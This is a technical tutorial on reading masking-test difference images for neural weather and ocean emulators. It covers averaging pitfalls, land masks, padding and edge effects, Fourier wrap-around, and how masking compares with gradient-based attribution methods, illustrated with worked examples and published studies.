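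Speckle also behaves differently in networks and in physical simulations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny initial differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in two physics-based models, but not in the AI weather models they tested. So if a tester runs the same masking test on a physical simulation, differences may appear far from the patch after a few days, wherever the patch is. The absence of such differences from the network's output doesn't show that the network has missed a particular teleconnection.

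### Sign and averages

Where D is negative, the original data had been raising the output compared with the fill. The sign therefore depends on the case as well as the network. Take the earlier example of a network that adds half of the patch's average anomaly to a distant cell. With the long-term mean as the fill, a warm case and a cold case give opposite changes:

| | Warm case | Cold case | Average |
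|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly in the patch | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Input change d | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Output change D | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Size of D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D divided by d | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The plain average of D is zero even though the network depends strongly on the patch in both cases. A tester who averages 20 difference images before looking at them could easily miss this dependence.

Researchers have avoided such cancellation in several ways. Fu averaged the absolute changes over 100 images. Xu and colleagues averaged positive and negative scores separately, although for attribution maps, not difference images. Kim and colleagues set negative gradients to zero before averaging, which would remove from the map any cell whose influence is always negative.

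Absolute values also have a drawback, because they keep noise from canceling too. If D is pure noise with standard deviation s, its average over 20 cases has a standard deviation of about 0.22s, but the average of its absolute value stays near 0.8s however many cases the tester adds. It is best to show both averages. Where the absolute average is well above the noise floor and the plain average is near zero, the response changes sign from case to case.

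Dividing D by the average d in the patch gives the response per degree of input change, but the ratio becomes unstable when d is small. Over many cases, Σ(D × d)/Σd² is a better estimate because it gives more weight to the cases where the input changed most. It works when the response is roughly proportional to the input change. If the output depends only on the size of the anomaly and not its sign, this estimate can be zero too, so the tester still needs the absolute average.

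### Areas blanked after the run

Ocean networks often calculate values over land and then discard them. Xu and colleagues multiply their emulator's output by a mask that removes the land, although the network predicts non-zero values there, especially near the shore. If the mask m is 0 on land and 1 at sea, and D is the difference before masking, the image shows m × D, which is zero over land whatever the network predicted there. A continent can then look as if it blocked the influence.

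The remedy is to save the output before applying the land mask, or at least to colour land differently from the exact zeros at sea. Raw values over land can show how far away a change in the input affects the output, but they are weak evidence of what the network learned if training ignored its errors there.

Land cells also distort the averages. In the invented example from the previous section, the outermost bin had 7,069 cells and an average change of 0.03°C. If the bin had also included 3,000 land cells with their changes set to zero, the total change of 212.1°C would have been divided by 10,069 cells, and the average would have dropped to 0.021°C. Masked cells, such as land, should be left out of every bin.

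### Reading one image from first look to verdict

In an invented example, an emulator forecasts ocean temperature a month ahead on a 70 by 125 grid. Its convolutions reach 24 cells in each direction, and it uses group normalisation with a single group. The tester chooses a month in which a patch 11 cells wide is unusually warm, and fills the patch with the long-term mean.

On the linear scale, the image is blue over the patch, where the output falls by up to 0.8°C, and pale blue around it. Everything else looks white, but that isn't enough to conclude that the network uses only local data.

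The logarithmic view also shows the blue halo fading steadily until it is lost in a weak background about 15 cells from the patch. That background is a faint red, averaging 0.004°C, or 0.5% of the peak. Fifty cells to the east, a compact spot has warmed by 0.020°C, five times as much as its surroundings. Land is exactly zero, but this is uninformative because the emulator masks it.

The changes are hundreds of times larger than the noise floor, so rounding isn't the cause. The spot is also well away from the grid's edges. The convolutions can't reach 50 cells, so the influence must have travelled through the normalisation layers, even though a physical link over this distance is possible within a one-month step.

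The tester plots D against the intact output for all the ocean cells beyond the convolutions' reach. The points lie close to a line, with D equal to about 0.004 plus 0.008 times the cell's temperature anomaly. The spot is a pool of water 2°C warmer than normal, where the line predicts a change of 0.020°C. The line also predicts a change of −0.012°C where the water is 2°C colder than normal, and the image does have a faint blue area where the water is that cold.

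In other months, the spot appears wherever the water is warmest. When the tester reruns the masked input with the means and standard deviations from the intact run, the spot and the red background vanish, but the halo stays.

This emulator responds to the patch locally, out to about 15 cells. The output also changed farther away, but that change comes from statistics of the whole grid, not from a link between these two places. The image gives no evidence of a learned teleconnection.

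## Telling a distant effect from an effect of padding and edges

A patch near the edge of the grid can produce a different response from the same patch in the middle, even if the network didn't learn to treat the two places differently. Depending on the padding, the response can weaken, gain a mirror image or reappear on the opposite side of the grid, where it looks like a distant effect.

### What cancels in the subtraction

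The output of a linear network is F(x) = Ax + c, where A is the dependence matrix and c is the part that doesn't depend on the input, such as the contribution of biases and constant padding. Both runs have the same c, so it cancels in the difference image, leaving D = Ad, where d is the change in the input. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong along an edge while the difference image shows nothing unusual there.

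Padding also affects A, and that effect doesn't cancel. In the double average, three routes lead from a cell to the output directly above it, one of them through the neighbour on the left. If the cell is the first in its row, that neighbour lies outside the grid, and padding replaces its value with zero before the second average. Only two routes remain, so masking a 9 there changes the output by −2 instead of −3.

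Padding can also switch off parts of a nonlinear network. Suppose a row holds 9 everywhere, and a layer averages three cells, subtracts 7 and replaces negative results with zero. The result is 2 in the interior. At the first cell, zero padding lowers the average to 6, so the result is zero. If masking lowers the second cell from 9 to 6, the results at the second and third cells fall from 2 to 1, but the result at the first cell stays at zero.

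Trained networks even learn to detect the padded border. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) found that about 2% of the filters (sets of weights that each produce one channel) in three image classifiers react distinctively to it. One filter responded along the second row from the top, where its 3×3 kernel didn't touch the padding, so an earlier layer must have passed information about the border inward. The response disappeared when they replaced the zeros in the padding with reflected data.

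They also warn that a row or column of zeros anywhere in the input will activate these filters. A zero-filled patch with straight sides could therefore act like an extra grid edge in the middle of the map.

### What each type of padding does to a nearby patch

Reflection padding mirrors the cells next to the edge without repeating the edge cell. Replication padding repeats the edge cell, and circular padding takes values from the opposite end. The table shows the result of applying the double average to a row of ten cells in which masking lowers each of the first two cells by 9.

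| Change in the output at cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5–8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data continue past the edge | −5 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero padding | −4 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection padding | −7 | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replication padding | −8 | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circular padding | −5 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Zero padding truncates the response. Reflection padding adds a response to a mirrored copy of the patch just outside the grid, and replication padding has a similar effect. With circular padding, the part of the response that runs off the left edge reappears on the right.

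Only circular padding can carry the response to a masked patch beyond the network's receptive field. A mirrored patch is never closer to an output cell than the real one, so reflection padding can strengthen a change within the receptive field but can't create one outside it, and the same is true of replication padding. A strong spot on the far side of the grid, well outside the receptive field, therefore can't come from zero, reflection or replication padding.

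Padding can also make some patch positions look more influential than others. With reflection padding, masking a single cell changes the outputs by a total of 6 if it is the first in the row, 11 if it is the second, and 9 if it is in the interior. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, found the same pattern in a deep image classifier by counting the routes from each input pixel to the output. Reflection padding raised the count for a line of pixels just inside the edge, zero padding lowered it near the edge, and circular padding gave all pixels the same count.

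One network can use several types of padding. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) describes a U-Net that pads the top edge with zeros, where the simulated fields should be close to zero, and the bottom edge with replicated values, where the metal should continue unchanged. The tester should therefore look up the padding for each edge separately.

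### Wrap-around on globes and in Fourier layers

Longitude wraps around, so circular padding from east to west is correct on a global grid. A response at 359° east to a patch at 1° east is local, since the two are two degrees apart. On a regional grid of the North Atlantic, the same padding would wrongly make North America and Europe neighbours. Circular padding from north to south is also wrong on a global grid, because the data beyond the North Pole continue down the opposite meridian, not up from the South Pole.

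Fourier layers treat the grid as periodic in every direction they transform, whatever padding the convolutions use. *Dandelion* (2026), which compares networks for simulating planetary flows, points out that this suits latitude–longitude data poorly because only longitude is periodic. If the 100 cells in the earlier example represent a line rather than a ring, a layer that passes 12 frequencies through unchanged still treats the first and last cells as neighbours, so changing the first cell alters the output at the last cell by 92% as much as at the first.

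McCabe, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stability of Autoregressive Neural Operators*, found this fault in FourCastNet, a global weather network built on Fourier layers. They used derivatives averaged over several samples to calculate how strongly the predicted wind at a point at the North Pole depended on each input location. The predicted wind was highly sensitive to the input at the South Pole. A masking test on that network could easily have shown an apparent link between the Arctic and the Antarctic.

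To remedy this, they joined the grid to a flipped copy of itself, shifted by half a turn, so that each column runs over the pole and back along the opposite meridian. The pole-to-pole sensitivity then disappeared. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023), in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, instead replaced the flat waves with waves defined on the sphere.

For regional grids, *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) describes adding a margin around the domain or extending the data so that opposite edges meet smoothly. A margin moves the domain's opposite edges apart but doesn't fully separate them, because every wave still spans the enlarged grid.

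Moving the patch away from the left edge helps to identify a wrapped response, which shrinks and slides off the right edge as the patch moves. A learned response to the patch would normally stay in place while its strength changed.

### How far edge effects travel

In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) measured how far from an edge a network can still tell where something is. They shrank photographs to 56 by 56 pixels and placed each in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black square 112 pixels wide. The network had to name the corner. Because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere, the network can only do this by using the edges. They then surrounded the square with black borders up to 512 pixels wide.

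A network with a receptive field of 33 pixels failed far from the edges, but a ResNet-18 still succeeded with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224-pixel photograph is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so edge effects can reach all of it. Random convolution weights worked only fairly close to the edge, weights trained on ordinary photographs worked farther away, and weights trained for this task worked farthest away. Testing an untrained copy of a network may therefore show edge effects with a shorter reach than those in the trained network.

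In another experiment, the network had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. During training, one class always appeared near the top of the picture and the other near the bottom. Kayhan and van Gemert then swapped the heights:

| Treatment of the edge | Accuracy, same heights as in training | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
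| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Zero padding, twice as wide | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |

Removing the padding didn't remove the edge effect, because kernels then pass over the outermost cells fewer times than the inner ones. Wider zero padding did remove it, because every weight in the kernel then passes over every cell.

In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict each pixel's horizontal position from a frozen network's internal values. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.41 for zero padding, 0.30 for circular, 0.22 for replication and 0.21 for reflection. The correlation for circular padding was higher than the results with the red and green blocks would suggest. Islam and colleagues think this is because opposite sides of a photograph rarely match, which leaves a jump at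 the edge. The blocks were on a plain black background, so there was no jump. Circular padding would probably behave on a regional map more as it did on the photographs.

They also measured how the effect varied with distance from the border, by placing 32-pixel images on canvases with 3 by 3 to 13 by 13 positions and training classifiers with and without zero padding. The gap in accuracy was largest in the outermost ring and narrowed towards the middle, where it was still substantial. On the largest white canvas, whose central position is 192 pixels from the edge, accuracy averaged over all positions was 79.7% with padding and 24.9% without. On a black canvas, it was 81.7% with padding and 78.8% without. Black pixels are zeros, so they had much the same effect as padding, which makes the warning about zero-filled patches more credible.

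The gap at the centre is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares separately trained networks. Part of the gap reflects what each network learned, not how far an edge's influence travels in a single run. The visible effect can also be modest in networks that output a grid. When Islam and colleagues tested a segmentation network with zero padding on street scenes, its overlap with the correct labels was 72.6% in the outermost 5% of the image and 74.0% overall. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) reports that stitching artefacts in an image-sharpening network were no longer visible after cropping five pixels from each edge of the output.

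Padding probably has a strong effect within a few cells of the edge and a faint one that extends much farther. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) similarly describes position information as starting at the edges and weakening towards the centre. The faint effect hardly matters for most uses, but it can matter in a masking test, where changes far from the mask may be just as faint.

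Researchers can easily mistake an edge effect for a finding. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) found a group of units in a vision network that responded strongly to every stimulus. The group disappeared when the researchers sampled only the centre of each internal grid, which showed that padding had caused it. They still kept those units in their main analysis because padding artefacts are part of how the network normally works.

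When a network is applied repeatedly, errors at the edge can move inward. *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025) describes a network that predicts the flow of hot rock inside a planet. With zero or replication padding, errors at the boundary produced artificial bubbles of hot material that rose quickly and destabilised the simulation. If masking a patch of the input shifted such a bubble slightly, the difference image would show a strong change wherever the bubble had risen to, which could be far from both the patch and the edge.

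### Uneven padding from strides

A kernel with a stride of 2 can cover the padding on one side of the grid and miss it on the other. On a row of eight cells with one padded cell at each end, a three-wide kernel is centred on cells 1, 3, 5 and 7. It covers the padding on the left but stops at cell 8 on the right. With nine cells, it is also centred on cell 9 and covers the padding at both ends.

Alsallakh and colleagues give the general condition. If a layer has kernel size k, stride s and p padded cells on each side, and turns h cells into h′, the padding is even when

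h = s(h′ − 1) + k − 2p

The condition must hold at every layer with a stride above 1. Many image classifiers have five such layers, so their input width must be 32a + 1 for some whole number a. A width of 225 pixels meets this requirement, but the usual 224 does not. Several networks trained at 224 had lopsided average kernels near these layers. Retraining at 225 strongly reduced the asymmetry and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%.

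On a grid 70 cells high and 125 cells wide, a 5 by 5 kernel with stride 2 and two padded cells on each side covers all the padding at the left and right edges, but misses the last padded row at the bottom. Two patches at equal distances from the top and bottom edges could therefore give different responses for reasons unrelated to the data.

### Counting the cells free of padding

An output cell is free of padding only if its whole receptive field lies inside the grid. If the network reaches R cells in every direction, the outer R rows and columns on each side fail this test. An N by M grid therefore has (N − 2R) × (M − 2R) free cells, or none if either bracket is zero or negative. For a grid of 70 by 125:

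| Reach in each direction | Free cells | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 × 105 = 5,250 | 60% |
| 20 | 30 × 85 = 2,550 | 29% |
| 30 | 10 × 65 = 650 | 7% |
| 35 or more | 0 | 0% |

For a network that shrinks and enlarges the grid, whose reach can be lopsided, the tester should trace back the outputs nearest each edge.

The simplest way to exclude padding effects is to compute the influence curve only from output cells whose receptive fields lie entirely inside the grid. The masked patch can be anywhere, even on the edge, because every path from it to one of these cells also stays inside the grid.

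When a network's receptive field is large, there are often no output cells that padding can't affect. *Shallow may be better* (2026) studies networks that measure fluid motion from pairs of images. It calculates that one deep design needs padding equivalent to as much as 189 input pixels on each side of images 256 pixels wide, which is enough for padding to affect every output.

A looser rule bases the discarded margin on the effective receptive field. Buglakova and colleagues used this rule for a network whose attention reaches the whole input. They discarded 32 pixels around each tile and found that, with suitable normalisation, mismatches between neighbouring tiles became almost unnoticeable. That may not be good enough for a masking test, so the tester should compare the remaining mismatch with the distant change.

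### Checks for edge effects

A constant input shows roughly how far in from the edges padding affects a particular network's output. Alsallakh and colleagues fed a traffic-light detector an input of zeros, so any pattern inside the network had to come from the padding. The first layer's output was uniform. The second layer's had a rim one pixel wide, which thickened in later layers and began to spread inward at the eighth. A tester can do the same with a forecast network, holding fixed inputs such as land maps constant too, and note how far from the edge the output becomes uniform. This distance is only a rough guide, because a constant input is unlike real data and may activate different parts of the network.

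Moving the patch and the scene together, as in the rotation check for global grids, also helps on a regional grid. The tester shifts the whole input, masks the same geographical region, and shifts the difference image back. An edge effect should then change. The shift should be a multiple of the network's total stride, so that alignment with the coarse cells stays the same. In the traffic-light detector, a clearly visible light scored only 7% when it fell within a certain band of the image, but it scored high when the scene was moved up or down. A tester who masked that light only in its original position might have concluded that the network ignored it.

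Shifting a regional map exposes an empty strip, which the tester has to fill with real data from outside the region. With enough of these data, the tester can also enlarge the grid so that the old edge becomes part of the interior. If a distant response survives, the old edge didn't cause it. This works only for networks that accept grids of different sizes, and normalisation layers should reuse the averages from the original grid. *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) suggests that a moderate margin may be enough. It trained regional weather networks with surrounding strips of real data up to 1,600 km wide, and found that the surrounding data were crucial but the width of the strip mattered little. That result concerns forecast accuracy, so for a masking test it is safer to add a margin at least as wide as the network's full reach.

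When no outside data are available, the tester can compare two patches that are the same distance from the target but different distances from the edge. On a grid 125 cells wide, patches at columns 5 and 85 are both 40 cells from a target at column 45, but the first is almost at the edge. Adding the same small bump at both positions keeps d equal. If the responses differ, that suggests an edge effect, although a current that flows past only one of the patches could also cause the difference.

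Changing the padding type is the easiest check to run and the hardest to interpret, because the network wasn't trained with the new padding. In *Partial Convolution based Padding*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2018) tested a padding method that scales up the sums near the edge to make up for the missing cells. A ResNet-50 trained with zero padding lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy when they switched it to this method, while one trained with this method lost less than one point when switched to zero padding. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that switching every layer from zero to reflection padding changed a classifier's outputs more than switching only the edge-detecting filters. They attribute the larger change to added noise.

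If a distant response stays the same under several padding types, padding is unlikely to be its cause. If it changes, the original padding may have produced it, or the new padding may have disrupted a real response. Retraining with the new padding avoids the disruption, but you are then testing a different network.

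## Masking compared with gradient-based attribution

A masking test covers only the patches that the tester tries. In gradient-based attribution, the tester picks one output cell, and a single calculation scores every input cell by how strongly that output responds to it. The scores are derivatives, so they describe the response to very small changes. Masking makes a large change, so a patch can have a large effect when masked but low gradient scores, or the reverse.

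### Rows and columns of the dependence matrix

In a nonlinear network, the entries of the dependence matrix are derivatives:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ

Entry (i, j) of the Jacobian matrix J is the change in output i per unit of change in input j, for changes small enough that the response is proportional. J depends on the input. In the toy network that averages twice, subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with zero, each row of J holds the weights (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)/9 when the input row is all 9s. When the input row is all zeros, every averaged value is well below the threshold of 2, so every entry of J is zero.

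A tester can read this matrix in three ways:

- A masked run shows how every output responds to one finite change d. If the patch is a single cell, the difference image is a finite version of one column. For a larger patch, it is a finite version of several columns added together, each multiplied by the change in its cell.
- A forward-mode derivative gives Jd, the same combination of columns for an infinitesimal change. The software carries the derivative through the network from input to output, alongside the ordinary values.
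- A backward pass gives one row, the effect of every input on one output. This is back-propagation, continued to the input.

Weather centres had both kinds of derivative long before they had neural networks. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, note that the forward-mode derivative is equivalent to a tangent linear model, which carries a small disturbance forwards through a physical simulation. The backward pass is equivalent to an adjoint model, which traces a forecast quantity back to the starting state. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, describes sensitivity analysis as the main use of adjoints, from which all the others derive.

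The forward-mode derivative is the gradient-based method most similar to a masking test. If the tester runs the network once with a small bump added to the data and once with it subtracted, half the difference between the two outputs, divided by the bump's height, approaches this derivative as the bump shrinks. Forward mode also avoids subtracting two nearly equal outputs, so rounding doesn't hide small effects. In the stack of twenty averaging layers described earlier, the cell 20 places away had too little weight for a masking test in single precision to detect. The derivative would still detect it, because single precision can store 1/3²⁰. An influence this small has no practical importance, but it proves that a route exists from that cell to the output.

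### What each calculation costs

The North Atlantic emulator has 8,750 output cells and 36 monthly input maps, which makes 315,000 input values. For a network of that size, the number of runs depends on whether the tester wants a column or a row:

| Calculation | Runs to find where one patch has an effect | Runs to find which inputs affect one output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (plus one intact run) | 1 | 315,000 |
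| Forward-mode derivative | 1 | 315,000 |
| Backward pass | 8,750 | 1 |

According to Chrust's *TL & AD Models for 4D-Var*, a training lecture from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a tangent linear run takes about 1.5 times as long as a run of the ordinary model. In a neural network, a forward and backward pass together usually take about three times as long as a forward pass alone. If a forward pass takes 0.1 seconds, filling in the whole matrix for one case would take about 44 minutes with backward passes and almost nine hours with single-cell masks. The matrix would occupy 11 gigabytes in single precision.

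Backward passes also need much more memory, because they reuse the intermediate values of every layer. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes computing gradients back through every six-hour step of a GraphCast forecast. Memory use grows with the length of the forecast, so the researchers used the coarser one-degree version of the network. A masked run can discard each layer's values as soon as later layers no longer need them. Masking also works when the tester can only submit inputs and receive outputs.

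One backward pass can cover a whole output region if the tester combines the region's cells into one number, usually their mean. But opposite responses cancel in a mean. If warming an input cell raises the predicted temperature by 0.1°C in half of the region and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the gradient of the mean with respect to that cell is zero.

One remedy is to multiply each output cell by a random sign before summing. Over many random draws, the average squared gradient at an input approaches the sum of the squared entries in that input's column of the Jacobian, because the products of different entries average to zero. About twenty backward passes are enough to roughly rank all 315,000 inputs by their total effect on the region.

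### The exact link through integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, connect the two approaches exactly. The method follows a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient along the way. For output i, the score of input j is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

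Now let the baseline be the masked input, so that x′ = x + d. Outside the patch, x and x′ are equal, so every score there is zero. To add up the scores inside the patch, let φ(α) be the value of output i at the point α along the path. By the chain rule, the slope of φ is the sum over all inputs of (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, which is the sum of the quantities that the scores integrate. Integrating a slope gives the total change, so

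Σⱼ IGⱼ = φ(1) − φ(0) = Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(x′) = −Dᵢ

Integrated gradients measure the intact output minus the baseline output, so the scores inside the patch add up to the masking difference with its sign reversed. This holds even though the network has kinks where it replaces negative numbers with zero, because its output is still continuous and has a well-defined slope almost everywhere.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the version for a single cell. The effect of masking a cell to zero equals the cell's original value times the average derivative as that cell alone varies between zero and its original value.

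Masking is still useful despite the identity, because one masked run gives the total for every output. Integrated gradients take 20 to 300 gradient calculations for one output, by Sundararajan and colleagues' estimate, but they show which cells inside the patch account for the change. The scores must add up to the total, so the tester can also check the calculation. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) computed integrated gradients for Aurora, Microsoft's weather model, and the sum of the scores missed the total by about 1% or less in most cases.

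### Why an all-zero baseline gives a different answer

Many studies use an all-zero baseline instead of the masked input. The path then changes the whole grid at once, and the scores inside the patch no longer have to add up to the masking difference. A function that Sundararajan and colleagues use for another comparison shows how large the discrepancy can be. The output is the smaller of two inputs, which hold 1 and 3. All the scores in this table are intact minus masked or baseline:

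| Method | Score of the input holding 1 | Score of the input holding 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask that input to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, that input masked as baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first input is always smaller along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so it receives the whole score. But masking the second input lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the second input were a distant patch, a tester who used the all-zero baseline would conclude that the network ignores it.

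The Shapley value averages the effect of masking an input over every possible order of masking the inputs. As Sarpong and Commey explain, an ordinary masking test measures that effect only when every other input is intact. Effects from separate patches don't generally add up to a meaningful total. In the table, for example, the two masking effects add up to 2, although the output is 1.

An all-zero baseline can still suit other questions. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) compare two baselines in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, using the network that predicts global mean temperature from an annual map. With a zero baseline, the scores explain why the prediction is 15.4°C and not 0°C, and they are spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the scores explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and land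 and mid-latitude oceans stand out. Neither set of scores shows what the network would predict if only one region had been different.

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) warns that the intermediate inputs along the path may be physically meaningless. If the fill comes from another case with a storm in a different position, the midpoint of the path contains two half-strength storms. The choice of path doesn't affect the total attribution over the patch, but it affects how that total is divided among the cells.

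### Where masking and gradients disagree

In a linear network, J is the same everywhere, so multiplying the gradient by the change in the input gives the exact masking result, D = Jd, for any patch. Ancona and colleagues proved that single-cell masking and the gradient methods they compared give additive scores for every set of inputs only if the network behaves linearly.

Even then, the gradient alone is a poor guide to importance. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, a person's future capital is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has the larger gradient, but if the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Similarly, a cell with a large gradient in a weather network may hardly ever vary, so the tester should multiply each gradient by d, or by the typical size of the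 anomaly in that cell, before comparing regions.

Two one-line functions show how the methods disagree in nonlinear networks. In both cases, the fill value is zero.

| | min(1, x) at x = 2 | x² − x at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Change predicted from the gradient | 0 | −1 |
| Actual change from masking | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first function, from Sundararajan and colleagues, rises to 1 and then stays flat. A small change at x = 2 has no effect, but masking moves the input to the bottom of the slope, so the output falls. Rainfall networks can behave like this if they replace negative rainfall predictions with zero. In a dry cell, the gradient may be zero for every input, even if masking a distant patch would make the network predict rain.

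The second function has the same value at 0 and at 1, so masking leaves the output unchanged even though the output depends on x. Filling with 0.5 instead changes the output by −0.25, which reveals the dependence. Adding 0.1 to x changes the output by +0.11, and subtracting 0.1 changes it by −0.09. Half the difference between these changes is 0.10, which matches the value expected from the gradient.

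Masking a patch can also change a distant output noticeably when each cell's gradient is tiny, because the effects of the cells add up. Suppose the output's gradient with respect to each cell of an 11 by 11 patch is 0.001, and masking lowers every cell by 2°C. The output changes by 121 × 0.001 × (−2), or about −0.24°C. If the largest gradient on the map is 0.5, a threshold of 1% would hide the whole patch. For the same reason, cells outside the effective receptive fields that Luo and colleagues measured can still matter as a group.

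The reverse happens when gradients alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 from cell to cell. The gradient map looks vivid, but lowering every cell in the patch by the same amount hardly changes the output, because the contributions cancel.

Gradient maps of deep networks also tend to be noisy. The *WassersteinGrad* paper attributes this to gradients that vary sharply between nearby inputs. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Ancona and colleagues found that in a large image classifier, all the gradient methods gave noisier maps than masking and did not reliably give the sign of an effect.

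They also measured how well scores for single pixels predict the effect of removing several pixels together. For each set size, they removed 100 random sets of pixels from each image and correlated the actual change in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores. Single-pixel masking did best for very small sets, but its correlation fell as the sets grew. Integrated gradients better predicted the joint effect of many pixels. Masking a whole patch is therefore a better way to measure its effect than adding up the results of masking its cells one at a time.

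### DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation

DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients in a single backward pass. At each nonlinear step, it replaces the slope with the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from a baseline. For example, a network can compute min(1, x) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1, which matches integrated gradients.

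Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients, but failed in networks that multiply internal values together. Attention multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input, so the same problem probably affects transformers. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can also score input features differently in two networks whose outputs are identical for every input.

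Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass more crudely. Like an ordinary gradient, it passes nothing back through inactive ReLUs, but it also discards any negative value that reaches a ReLU on the way back. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can give a score of zero to an input that changes the output. For min(1, x) built as above, the score is zero at x = 2 and also at x = 0.5, where the true gradient is 1. At x = 0.5, the minus sign in front of the ReLU makes the backward value negative, so the method discards it. A blank area in a guided backpropagation map is therefore not evidence that the network ignores that area.

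### Testing gradients against an exact physical reference

A gradient can describe a network correctly even if the network has learned the physics badly. The clearest evidence is in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). They simulated convection in a two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below, on a grid of 128 by 64 cells, and trained four emulators on the same 50 simulations. For each emulator, they computed the gradient of the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead, then compared it with the correct gradient for these equations, which they obtained from an adjoint of the simulation.

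The relative forecast error stayed below about 0.12 for all four emulators over 100 steps. The gradients differed far more:

| Emulator | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity to the adjoint | Relative error of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB (attention along each axis) | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer (attention in shifting windows) | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
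| AFNO (adaptive Fourier layers) | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO (Fourier layers) | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when their patterns are unrelated. The relative error is the size of the difference between the two gradients divided by the size of the correct one, so a blank map would score 1. Three of the four emulators had gradients that scored worse than that. The Swin Transformer made the second-best forecasts, but its gradient was about as poor as the worst forecaster's. The correct gradient formed a continuous band leading upstream from the target, while the Swin Transformer's was broken into positive and negative patches.

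Chen and colleagues then added finite disturbances to the starting states and ran the emulators again. Each emulator's gradient closely predicted that emulator's own response. So the gradients were accurate for the networks, and most of the error lay in what the networks had learned. A masking test can likewise confirm that a network responds to a distant patch, but not that the real fluid would respond the same way.

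The four emulators differ in how they handle distance, but also in size and other details. Chen and colleagues suggest that the emulators' architectures explain the differences in the gradients, but say that only controlled experiments could confirm this.

### Distant oceans in an El Niño forecast

Chen and colleagues also studied CTEFNet, a network that forecasts El Niño up to 24 months ahead. It takes twelve months of nine ocean and atmosphere variables and predicts an index of sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific. They averaged the network's gradients over 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021.

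The forecast also depended on the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. Cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic raised the predicted index from about nine months before the peak, as did cooler water in the eastern Indian Ocean from about six months before. Both effects fit known mechanisms in which cooling weakens rising air over those oceans and changes the winds over the Pacific.

The maps show only cells that passed a significance test at the 5% level. The grid has about 21,600 cells, so roughly 1,000 could pass by chance if none had any effect, and small isolated areas are therefore weak evidence. The Atlantic signal is more convincing because it grew over several months and the overall pattern remained when the researchers left out each of the three strongest events in turn.

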